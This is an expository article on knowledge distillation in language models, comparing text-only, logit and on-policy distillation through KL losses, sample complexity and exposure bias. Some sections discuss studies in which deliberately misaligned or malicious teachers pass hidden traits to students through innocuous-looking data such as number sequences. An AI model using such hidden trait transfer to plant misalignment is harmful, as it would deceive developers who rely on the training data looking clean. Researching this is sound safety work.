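# How Much of a Teacher Model's Behaviour Passes Through Text, Output Probabilities and On-Policy Grading

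## What is the student shown, and what would it mean to match the teacher?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. Developers of language models use it to move the abilities of a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run, and to combine several specialist models into one. The student has usually had a good deal of training before distillation starts, so distillation shifts its existing behaviour towards the teacher's.

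A developer can train a student to match a teacher using three signals. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote, from that text plus the probabilities the teacher gave to every other continuation it could have written, or from the teacher's token-by-token grades of text the student writes itself. The teacher also has behaviours beyond the skill the developer wants to copy. A model that solves algebra problems well also has a tone, favourite phrasings, and a way of answering medical questions, which never come up in algebra training. How much of this other behaviour reaches the student, and through which signal, matters to anyone who chooses a teacher for one skill.

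### From a prefix to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It writes one token at a time. At each step its input is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus every token written so far, and its output is one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

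$$p(v \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

Here $c$ is the prefix, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $\tau$ is the temperature (normally 1), and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens in its vocabulary and, given the prompt "Name a good pet", assigns "cat", "dog" and "owl" logits of 3.91, 3.89 and 0. Their exponentials are about 50, 49 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. At temperature 2, the same logits give 0.47, 0.46 and 0.07. The ranking stays the same, but "owl" becomes more likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "cat" approaches 1.

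To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, so each token becomes part of the input for every later one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix. A reader who sees only the drawn token "dog" cannot tell that "cat" was slightly more likely or that "owl" had a one in a hundred chance.

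### Three signals, three losses

Training makes small changes to the student's weights to lower a number called the loss. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give the losses for all three signals side by side. Below, $p_T$ denotes the teacher's next-token probabilities, $p_S$ the student's, and $c_t$ the prefix before position $t$ of a response $y$.

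Text-only distillation is ordinary fine-tuning on responses sampled from the teacher. Researchers also call it SFT (supervised fine-tuning), sequence-level distillation or black-box distillation. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote:

$$L_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\Big[-\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

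The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}$ means an average over responses drawn from the teacher. If the teacher wrote "dog" and the student had given it a probability of 0.35, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.35 = 1.05$. If the student had given it 0.09, the loss would be 2.41 and the correction would be stronger.

Logit distillation keeps the teacher's text but replaces the single drawn token with the teacher's full output probabilities. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, from teacher to student:

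$$L_{\text{logit}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\Big[\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid c_t)}{p_S(v \mid c_t)}\Big]$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. This version, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, is called the forward KL.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives an identity that links these two losses: the average loss on tokens drawn from the teacher equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of how spread out the teacher's choices are. The student doesn't affect the teacher's entropy, so the student that minimises one loss also minimises the other. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, draws the same conclusion, treating sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the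 teacher's distribution. The equality holds for an average over unlimited samples, but a real training set has a limited number of them, and often just one continuation of any given long prefix.

On-policy distillation changes who writes. The student answers the prompt, and the teacher's probabilities on the student's own text supply the signal. The usual loss is the reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's:

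$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\Big[\sum_t \sum_v p_S(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p_S(v \mid c_t)}{p_T(v \mid c_t)}\Big]$$

The inner sum needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Many implementations avoid that expense. They ask the teacher for one number per position, the probability it would have given to the token the student just wrote, and compute a grade from it:

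$$r_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

A positive grade means the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and the update makes that token more likely, while a negative grade makes it less likely. The average grade over tokens sampled from the student equals the negative of the reverse KL at that prefix, so raising the average reduces the mismatch.

Training should treat the grade as a constant and use it to scale the gradient of the student's log-probability, $\log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)$, as reinforcement learning does with a reward. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the reverse-KL gradient at a fixed prefix. Because the grade contains the student's own probability, a programmer might differentiate the grade by mistake. But the gradient of $\log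 p_S(y_t \mid c_t)$, averaged over tokens the student draws, is exactly zero, so these updates would cancel out on average.

The per-position update treats each prefix as fixed, so it ignores how changing an early token changes which prefixes the student reaches later. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by grading each token on the sum of all the log-ratios from that position to the end of the response, so an early token's grade also reflects the later mismatches it leads to. This sum varies a great deal from one response to the next, which makes the grades noisy. Thinking Machines considers only the immediate token and reports that looking further ahead did not improve results.

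### Forward and reverse KL on three tokens

The pet example shows how differently the two directions treat the same mistake. Compared with the teacher above, one student spreads its probability broadly and names the owl far too often, while another concentrates on "cat" and largely neglects "dog".

| | cat | dog | owl | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
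| Broad student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow student | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, and reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. The narrow student gives "dog" too little probability, which contributes $0.49 \times \ln(0.49/0.09) = 0.83$ to its forward KL, where the term is weighted by the teacher's probability of 0.49. In the reverse KL the weight is the student's own 0.09, and the term is $-0.15$. The broad student gives "owl" too much probability, which contributes $0.30 \times \ln(0.30/0.01) = 1.02$ to its reverse KL, more than the total, but $-0.03$ to its forward KL. Forward KL therefore penalises a student for giving too little probability to outputs the teacher often produces, while reverse KL penalises it for giving too much to outputs the teacher rarely produces.

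The sampled-token grades reproduce the reverse figure. The broad student gets a grade of $+0.36$ for writing "cat", $+0.34$ for "dog" and $-3.40$ for "owl". The average, weighted by how often the student writes each, is $-0.78$.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters because smaller students cannot copy the teacher perfectly. If they could, both measures would be zero. Gu and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. With forward KL, the curve stretches over both peaks and puts weight on the valley between them, where the original has almost none. With reverse KL, the curve fits one peak and leaves out the other, a pattern researchers call mode-seeking. Gu and colleagues argue that this suits text generation, where the valley corresponds to sentences the teacher would hardly ever write. Forward KL was nonetheless the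 standard objective in early work. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a recent move towards reverse KL, and notes that the two are equivalent in theory only if the student has enough capacity and is optimised exactly, which is rarely the case for language models.

### What varies between the methods

Each method's name refers to a combination of choices that a developer can make separately. Three of these choices matter most for what a student can learn.

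A student given only mathematics problems as prompts receives the teacher's signal only while working on mathematics, whatever form the signal takes. The developer chooses the prompts in all three methods. Text-only distillation also needs the teacher's answer to each prompt, while on-policy distillation needs only the prompts. A fair comparison of methods holds the prompts constant, as Askin and colleagues do. They also match the batch size and the number of training steps, and tune the learning rate separately for each method.

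Another choice is who writes the prefixes. They can come from the teacher, the student, a slightly earlier version of the student, or a person. If a person wrote the text, the teacher only supplies probabilities along it. Mixtures are also common. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) make the fraction of training responses that come from the student adjustable from 0 to 1. Gu and colleagues mix at every token, drawing from a blend of 20 per cent teacher and 80 per cent student probabilities, because a small student on its own sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher gave high scores.

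Who writes the training text matters because of exposure bias, the mismatch between the prefixes a student sees in training and the ones it produces when it writes on its own. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by training the student on text it generates itself.

The remaining choice is how much of the teacher's distribution to show the student at each position. A token sampled from the teacher shows the student only one possible output, while the full output probabilities show how likely the teacher is to produce each token. A developer can also pass on the probabilities of only the teacher's few most likely tokens, usually called top-k. The developer then has to decide what to do with the probability of the tokens left out, and Zhang points out that rescaling the kept probabilities to sum to one produces a different objective from the full comparison. In sampled-token on-policy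 distillation, a grade is one number about a token that the student picked. Training on that grade can lower the student's probability of "owl", but the student is not shown which token the teacher would have produced instead.

Two methods therefore share the name on-policy distillation. In the sampled-token form, which Thinking Machines uses and Askin and colleagues test, the student is shown only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. In the full-vocabulary form, it is shown the teacher's probability for every possible token, as in logit distillation, but on text the student wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a recent family of Chinese models, says the developers chose the full-vocabulary form because the sampled-token estimate, though it saves resources, gives noisy updates that often make training unstable. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens and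 teachers of up to trillions of parameters, storing every probability would have been impractical, so they stored the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recomputed the logits from it during training.

| Method | Prompts needed | Who writes the prefixes | What the teacher reveals at each position | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only distillation | Prompts with teacher answers | Teacher | One sampled token | Cross-entropy on that token |
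| Logit distillation | Prompts with existing answers | Usually the teacher | All probabilities, or the top few | Forward KL |
| On-policy, sampled-token | Prompts alone | Student | Its probability of the student's token | Reverse KL, estimated |
| On-policy, full-vocabulary | Prompts alone | Student | All probabilities, or the top few | Reverse KL, sometimes forward |

The direction of the KL is another setting, and its link to the method is more a matter of convention than of mathematics. Agarwal and colleagues trained students on text the students had generated, using forward KL over the full vocabulary, reverse KL, and blends of the two, and found that the best choice depended on the task. When Askin and colleagues compare logit distillation with on-policy distillation, they change who writes the prefixes, how much the student is shown, and the direction of the KL. Any of these changes,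 alone or in combination, could explain a difference in the results.

Access to the teacher also limits the options. A developer who can see only the text that another company's model produces can use only text-only distillation. Sampled-token grading requires access to the probabilities the teacher assigns to text supplied by someone else, and matching full probabilities normally requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

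### Matching on the training text and matching dispositions

All of these losses are averages over prefixes, so they constrain the student only at the prefixes included in the average. If a student reaches a forward KL of exactly zero, its probabilities equal the teacher's at every prefix that has a nonzero probability of occurring in training, but they may differ at any other prefix.

Two teacher models could give identical output probabilities on every cooking question a developer asks them, such as how long to rest a steak, and still give opposite advice about honesty. If someone asked them, "I found an accounting error that favours me. Should I tell my business partner?", one might recommend telling the partner today, while the other might recommend saying nothing and explain how to hide the error. A student trained only on the cooking questions would get the same training data from either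 teacher, so no loss computed on that data can show whether the student would recommend honesty or concealment.

The two teachers differ in a disposition, meaning how a model would respond to an input, whether or not that input occurs in training. A student matches the teacher on the training distribution if it agrees with the teacher, on average, over the prefixes that training supplies. To match the teacher's dispositions, it must also agree on inputs that training doesn't supply. A disposition can be a matter of degree. If a teacher recommends concealment in three answers out of a hundred, a faithful student would do so at the same rate.

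Dispositions can still pass through distillation. The student is one network, and the weights that produce its answers about steak also produce its answers about accounting, so training on one changes the other in some way. The losses don't determine what that change is. It depends on how the student generalises, and therefore on its starting weights, the prompts and the signal. Two teachers with identical probabilities are also less common than they might seem, because teachers that appear to agree on every cooking question may still differ slightly in probabilities that no reader of their answers would notice.

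In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave the method its name, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted the student to generalise in the same way as the teacher, including to inputs it had never been shown. To test this, they removed every 3 from the student's training set of handwritten digits and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for images of the other digits. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because training had pushed a single number, its bias for the class "3", far too low. When they raised that bias by hand, the student classified 98.6 per cent of the threes correctly.

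The experiment is striking but limited as evidence about dispositions. The researchers chose the correction that worked best on the test set. Also, although the student never saw a 3, the teacher's probabilities for each image of another digit reflected how much it resembled a 3. The training signal therefore contained information about 3s throughout, which a label such as "2" without the probabilities would not have provided.

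### How researchers measure what got through

Two of the measures that experiments use come directly from the losses. Mismatch on teacher prefixes is the KL between teacher and student on text that the teacher wrote, and it shows how well the student has learned what text-only and logit distillation train it to do. Mismatch on student prefixes is the KL on text that the student wrote, and it shows whether the two still agree when the student continues from its own text. A student can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Neither measure shows how the student behaves on prompts outside the set used to generate the text. Both also average over thousands of ordinary tokens, which can hide a large disagreement at the few positions where a habit or an opinion appears.

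For dispositions, researchers therefore sample many responses from the student on held-out prompts (ones not used in its training) and measure how often a target behaviour appears. Askin and colleagues count misaligned answers to requests for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries in medicine, finance and sport. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it is safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold avoids counting a student as misaligned when training has only made it incoherent.

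A student's rate of misaligned answers should be compared with its teacher's rate and with that of the model it started from. In one set of experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the deliberately misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6.7 per cent for the students' starting model. On a scale between those two rates, a student at 7 per cent has inherited almost none of the teachers' misalignment.

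The starting model is still an imperfect baseline, since almost any further training can shift a behaviour a little. A stricter comparison uses a control student, trained identically but from a teacher without the trait. The gap between the two students is the best evidence that a particular disposition has passed from teacher to student. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 2 per cent of the starting model's answers, 9 per cent of the control student's, and 12 per cent of those from the student whose teacher had the trait. That student's rate has risen by ten points, but only three of them come from the teacher's trait, and the other seven come from distillation itself.

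### From image classifiers to the models of 2026

Hinton and colleagues built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, who had compressed a group of models into a single one by matching logits. The 2015 paper added the temperature, which makes the small probabilities large enough to learn from, and the name "distillation". Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the method to machine translation and introduced the text-only version, in which the student trains on the teacher's translations. They generated these translations with beam search, which looks for the single most probable output, and mentioned sampling as an alternative. For English to German, the translation that beam search found had on average just 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability, yet students trained on such translations did well. In both papers, the student learned from prefixes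 it had not written. Two papers from 2023, which appeared at the same conference the following year, had the student learn from prefixes it wrote itself. Agarwal and colleagues took the idea from imitation learning in robotics, where a learner acts and an expert then labels the situations the learner reached. Gu and colleagues arrived at it through the reverse KL, which is averaged over the student's outputs and so requires samples from the student.

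All three signals were in use in 2026. Text-only distillation often comes first. In its mathematics experiments, for example, Thinking Machines trains the student on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts before it turns to grading. Developers use logit distillation on fixed text to repair the damage from cutting parts out of a network. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses it this way rather than training on student-written text, because generating that text after every round of cutting would take far more computation.

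Use of on-policy distillation has grown the fastest. Zhang finds it in the public technical reports on Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, where its uses include transferring abilities from strong models to weak ones and preserving skills that later training might erase. DeepSeek-V4's developers first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used full-vocabulary reverse KL to merge more than ten of these teachers into one student. This step replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage used for the previous version.

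## Do full output probabilities carry anything that enough sampled text would not?

On prefixes in the teacher's text, a student could in principle learn everything from enough sampled tokens that it could learn from the full output probabilities. Both signals push the student in the same direction on average, but they differ in how much each push varies, and averaging out the variation can take anywhere from a handful of samples to billions. Real training sets are finite, so the probabilities can carry a good deal of information that the sampled text doesn't.

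### The same gradient on average

Training follows the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each of the student's logits changes. Take a fixed prefix $c$ after which the teacher wrote the token $y$. The gradient of the text-only loss for the student's logit on any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{text}}}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v \mid c) - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = y]$ is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the written token becomes more likely and all the others less likely. Over many draws from the teacher, the indicator equals 1 with probability $p_T(v \mid c)$, so the average gradient is

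$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[\frac{\partial L_{\text{text}}}{\partial z_v}\right] = p_S(v \mid c) - p_T(v \mid c)$$

This is also the gradient of the forward KL. For the broad student in the pet example (0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, against the teacher's 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01), the gradients are:

| Signal at this prefix | How often | cat | dog | owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes "cat" | 50% | −0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
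| Teacher writes "dog" | 49% | 0.35 | −0.65 | 0.30 |
| Teacher writes "owl" | 1% | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.70 |
| Average over the teacher's text | | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.29 |
| Full probabilities | Every time | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.29 |

*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that replacing the teacher's probabilities with a random estimate preserves the average gradient, as long as the estimate averages to the true probabilities. A single sampled token, treated as a distribution with all its weight on that token, is the crudest such estimate. This is why the two losses have the same minimum with unlimited text.

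The noise is large, though. The gradient for "cat" averages −0.15, but each sample gives either −0.65 or 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 100 samples at this prefix reduces that to 0.05. The noise also doesn't fade as the student improves. Once the student matches the teacher exactly, full probabilities always give a gradient of zero, while each sample still gives −0.5 or 0.5 for "cat".

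### What it costs to learn a probability from samples

Suppose the teacher gives some token a probability of 0.001 after a particular prefix. The chance of missing that token in $n$ samples of the next token is $0.999^n$, which falls below 5 per cent only after about 3,000 samples. Estimating the token's probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 samples, whereas the full output probabilities include that value the first time the prefix occurs.

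Small differences in common tokens are expensive too. Suppose one teacher gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.12 after some prefix and another gives it 0.10. To tell them apart with a conventional test (a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference), the number of samples needed from each teacher is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.12 \times 0.88 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.12 - 0.10)^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

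Someone reading the two teachers' answers would never notice a gap this small, but a student trained on full probabilities receives it exactly.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, analyse the general case of a finite set of $S$ inputs and $A$ possible labels, where each input has its own label probabilities, unrelated to those for other inputs. For each kind of signal, they prove how fast the best possible student's worst-case error falls as the number of samples $n$ grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

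| What the student sees for each sample | Error shrinks in proportion to | Samples needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled label | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ | 100 times as many |
| The label and the teacher's probability for it | $SA/n$ | 10 times as many |
| The teacher's probability for every label | $S/n$ | 10 times as many |

The number of labels, which for a language model is the size of the vocabulary, does not appear in the last row. This is because seeing an input once reveals all of its probabilities, so the only remaining error is on inputs that were never seen.

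The middle row matches a service that returns each token with its probability, as an early version of OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 did. The probability helps only if the developer trains the student with a suitable loss. Zhao and Zhu show that if each token's loss is weighted by the teacher's probability for it, the student converges on the teacher's probabilities squared and rescaled. In the pet example it would learn 0.51, 0.49 and 0.0002, so the owl would appear once in 5,000 answers instead of once in 100. A squared-error loss on the log-probabilities avoids this problem and reaches the faster rate.

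### Why students manage with fewer repeats

The student processes every prefix with the same weights, so evidence from one counts towards others. If it had to learn each prefix separately, the sample requirements above would make text-only distillation hopeless, since a long prefix seldom occurs twice. If instead the teacher raises a certain word's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 after thousands of different prefixes, and the student can represent this shift with a single adjustable quantity, then one sample at each of 3,800 prefixes is as informative as 3,800 samples at one prefix. If the shift applied at every token, four responses of 1,000 tokens would be enough.

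*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. The researchers gave teacher models a standing instruction to favour a particular animal or to behave maliciously, then had them write number sequences. For each sequence, they computed how much higher its log-probability was under that instruction than under neutral ones. On average, this gap equals a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's output distribution, though it can be negative for a single sequence.

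Liu and colleagues then trained students from the Qwen and Llama families on the sequences. A sequence's gap barely predicted how far one update on it would move the student towards the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging within groups explains some of the rise, but training a student on thousands of sequences averages over them in much the same way.

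Evidence can pool in this way only if a teacher's behaviour on different prefixes has common structure. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, tested for such structure using large tables of logits. Each row was the beginning of a text, and each column was a possible continuation and next token. The tables had up to 10,000 beginnings and as many continuations. In every trained model they examined, combining a small number of patterns in different proportions approximately reproduced the table. The number of patterns needed for a given accuracy did not seem to grow with the table. The structure appeared early in training and was absent from a model with random weights. A trained teacher's outputs on some prefixes therefore largely determine its outputs on others.

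Pooling also has a computational limit. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), gives the example of noisy parity, a standard hard problem that even a very simple language model can generate. The text consists of random bits followed by an answer bit, which indicates whether some hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. The answer is wrong at random, say 10 per cent of the time. Enough samples determine the hidden subset, but most theorists believe that no efficient method can find it when the string is long. With full probabilities, a learner can see the correct answer for every string, because the teacher gives it a probability of 0.9, and can then find the subset by solving linear equations.

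The paper's theorem covers a much wider class of models and gives an efficient algorithm for learning them from logits. But the algorithm lets the learner choose which prefixes to query, which distillation on fixed text doesn't allow, and the theorem assumes that the low-rank approximation improves far faster as patterns are added than it does in real models. Gradient training also doesn't solve systems of equations. So noisy parity shows that samples can hold information no practical learner could extract, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary text.

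### Where the equivalence breaks down

The argument depends on sampling text at temperature 1 from the whole vocabulary. Developers often use lower temperatures because the text is cleaner. Sampling at temperature 0.5 in effect squares the teacher's probabilities and rescales them, which again gives "owl" a probability of 0.0002. Top-p sampling, another common setting, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach some total, such as 95 per cent. "Cat" and "dog" already reach 99 per cent, so "owl" would never be sampled, however much text the teacher generated.

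Temperature works differently in logit distillation, where the developer normally applies the same temperature to teacher and student. If their softened probabilities match exactly, their logits differ only by an additive constant, so their probabilities at temperature 1 also match. For a student that can match the teacher, temperature therefore changes only how much each error counts. At high temperatures, the loss approaches the squared difference between centred logits, so an error in the logit for "owl" counts as much as an equal error in the logit for "cat".

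In an example adapted from Golowich and colleagues, one teacher gives two tokens logits of 40 and 0, and another gives them 40 and 20. A million samples from either would almost certainly contain only the first token. But at temperature 40, the first teacher's probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the second's become 0.62 and 0.38.

Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing the full set of probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with the Llama 3 vocabulary. Keeping only the top K probabilities saves much of that space, but it also breaks the equivalence. The student then minimises its loss by giving the missing tokens zero probability and scaling up the rest. If the kept tokens hold 80 per cent of the teacher's probability, the student makes each of them 1.25 times as likely as the teacher does.

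Anshumann and colleagues propose sampling from the teacher's probabilities instead of storing them in full. At each prefix they draw 50 tokens and use the observed frequencies as the target, which leaves about 12 distinct tokens to store. This is text-only distillation in which the teacher continues every prefix 50 times, so it directly tests whether enough sampled text is equivalent to full probabilities. They trained 300-million-parameter students on web text, using probabilities from a teacher ten times larger, and measured the angle between each method's gradient and the gradient from full probabilities.

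| Training target | Student's loss on held-out text | Angle to the full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The web text's own next token | 2.81 | |
| Top 12 probabilities | 2.87 | 58° |
| Top 50 probabilities | 2.80 | 48° |
| Top 300 probabilities | 2.76 | 30° |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.75 | 4° |
| All probabilities | 2.75 | 0° |

Training on a dozen sampled tokens did as well as training on probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while using only the 12 most likely tokens did worse than training without a teacher. Even with an average of 2.4 distinct tokens, sampling reached a loss of 2.77. Distilling an 8-billion-parameter model into a 3-billion-parameter one gave a similar result, with a loss of 2.35 for sampling, 2.34 for full probabilities and 2.50 for the top 12 tokens. Sampling can still fail if it is too noisy. Drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and reweighting them also gives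 the right gradient on average, but it made training diverge. Overall loss is also a poor measure of performance on rare tokens, which contribute almost nothing to it.

For a student too small to match the teacher, the equivalence holds only if logit distillation uses forward KL at temperature 1. Using a different temperature or divergence changes which errors the best small student makes.

Sampled text and full probabilities have different effects when training data is finite, even if everything else is equal. If the training set contains only one sampled continuation of a prefix, "dog", and the student trains on it many times, the text-only loss is lowest when the student gives "dog" a probability of 1. With full probabilities, the target remains 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 however many times the student trains on the prefix.

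More faithful targets don't always make a better student. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) added the sampled-token loss to the full-probability loss in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*. With unlimited data, this would change nothing. In their experiments, which included distilling a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion one, students trained on the mixture consistently scored higher on benchmarks than those trained on full probabilities alone, even though they matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's own prefixes. They attribute the gain to lower exposure bias.

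### Memorised facts in the small probabilities

Facts with no pattern behind them provide the most striking evidence that probabilities carry more than a practical amount of sampled text would. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) made 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and assigned each a random class out of 1,000. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to memorise all the pairs. They then trained students with the same architecture on the teacher's full class probabilities for some of the sequences, softened at temperature 20, and tested them on the rest.

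Since the classes were random, knowing the correct class for one sequence does not help with another, and guessing succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. Students trained on 20 per cent of the sequences classified 21 per cent of the held-out ones correctly. This rose to 52 per cent for students trained on half the sequences and 65 per cent for those trained on 80 per cent.

A simpler model shows how this is possible. In two-class logistic regression, the teacher's logit is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, so each logit gives the student a linear equation in the teacher's weights. Behrens and Zdeborová had a teacher with 1,600 weights memorise about 2,000 random pairs, then gave the student the exact logits for 80 per cent of them. This provided just over 1,600 equations for 1,600 unknowns, so the student could solve for the weights. Because the same weights stored all the pairs, the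 student also classified more than 99 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly.

In theory, unlimited sampling would recover the teacher's full output probabilities. But a teacher that has memorised its answers gives almost all its probability to the right one, so sampled labels would nearly always repeat it. If a wrong class has a probability of one in a billion, it would take about three billion samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

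The leakage depended on the small probabilities. In networks with one hidden layer, setting the smallest entries of each label to zero reduced accuracy on the held-out facts. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that the usual shortcut of keeping only the top K probabilities may therefore block this kind of transfer. The extra information also vanishes if the temperature is too close to zero or far too high.

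All these results came from favourable conditions. The data were synthetic, the students in the GPT-2 and regression experiments had the same architecture as their teachers, and the held-out inputs looked just like the training inputs. A student that is smaller than its teacher and has a different design has much less chance of reconstructing the teacher's weights or function.

### Prefixes outside the training data

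Training gave the student no direct information about the held-out facts. Neither sampled text nor full output probabilities constrain the student on such inputs, so any resemblance to its teacher there comes from how the student generalises.

The common structure in a teacher's logits gives a student a basis for generalising. Golowich and colleagues took 50 prompts from encyclopedia text and expressed each as a weighted combination of prompts made of scrambled tokens. They then generated continuations of the real prompts by combining the model's logits on the scrambled ones. These continuations were closer to the model's true output than those from an earlier version of the same model. However, they had fitted the weights using the model's logits on the real prompts followed by scrambled text. The experiment shows that the model's logits on very different prompts are linked, but a student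 in training would have to find that link without the logits used to fit the weights.

The signal a student learns from can also affect what it does on unseen inputs. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the sums in a modular addition task (addition that wraps round at 113, as hours do on a clock), and stopped after it had memorised those sums but before it had learned to add. Students trained on its probabilities at temperature 10 could recover memorised sums withheld from them, if they were given enough of the others. On sums the teacher had never learned, they did as badly as the teacher, even after training five times as long. At temperature 0.1, where the probabilities contain little more than the answers, students given enough sums learned to add correctly and outperformed their teacher.

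## Why does a student trained on the teacher's text drift when it writes alone?

After text-only or logit distillation, a student's own writing is the most common source of prefixes it hasn't trained on. This is called exposure bias, and it can cause the student's text to gradually stop resembling anything in the training set.

Suppose a teacher solves arithmetic problems step by step and always writes that 17 × 24 is 408. After training, the student writes 408 in 999 answers out of 1,000 and 418 in the remaining one. It then has to continue from a false statement that appears nowhere in the teacher's text. The training loss put no constraint on what the student does next, so it might use 418 in the rest of the calculation, contradict itself or correct the error. The teacher might well correct the error if it were given the same prefix, but its own text contains no such correction because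 it never makes the error.

A student can drift without making an outright error. If it is slightly more likely than its teacher to open with a joke, it will more often be continuing a jokey answer, and its tone may then move further from the teacher's. How far it moves depends on what the student does after its first departure. Before distillation, most students were trained on a wide range of text, including plenty that was flawed, so they can often continue sensibly.

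### What a single mistake can cost

Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, studied this problem before it arose in language models. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's average chance of a mistake per step in situations the expert reaches, let $H$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

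$$\text{extra cost of the learner} \le \epsilon H^2$$

The argument is short if the teacher always writes the same token after a given prefix. Until its first mistake, the student is on a prefix the teacher would have written, so the chance that it has made a mistake by any given point is at most $\epsilon H$. In the worst case, every token from then on is bad, for a total of at most $H$ bad tokens. Multiplying the two gives the bound of $\epsilon H^2$.

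The table shows the expected number of bad tokens for three students. Each makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per token while it is on track, but they differ in how quickly they recover.

| Length of response | Recovers at once | Takes 20 tokens on average | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 19 | 368 |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 | 196 | 9,001 |

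The last column comes from adding up the chance, at each token, that a mistake has already happened:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big) = H - \frac{(1-\epsilon)\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^H\big)}{\epsilon}$$

Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens multiplies the damage by 75 for the student that never recovers, while the damage grows roughly in proportion to length for a student that recovers, even slowly. All three students would have the same error rate on the teacher's prefixes, so a developer who measured only that rate could not tell them apart.

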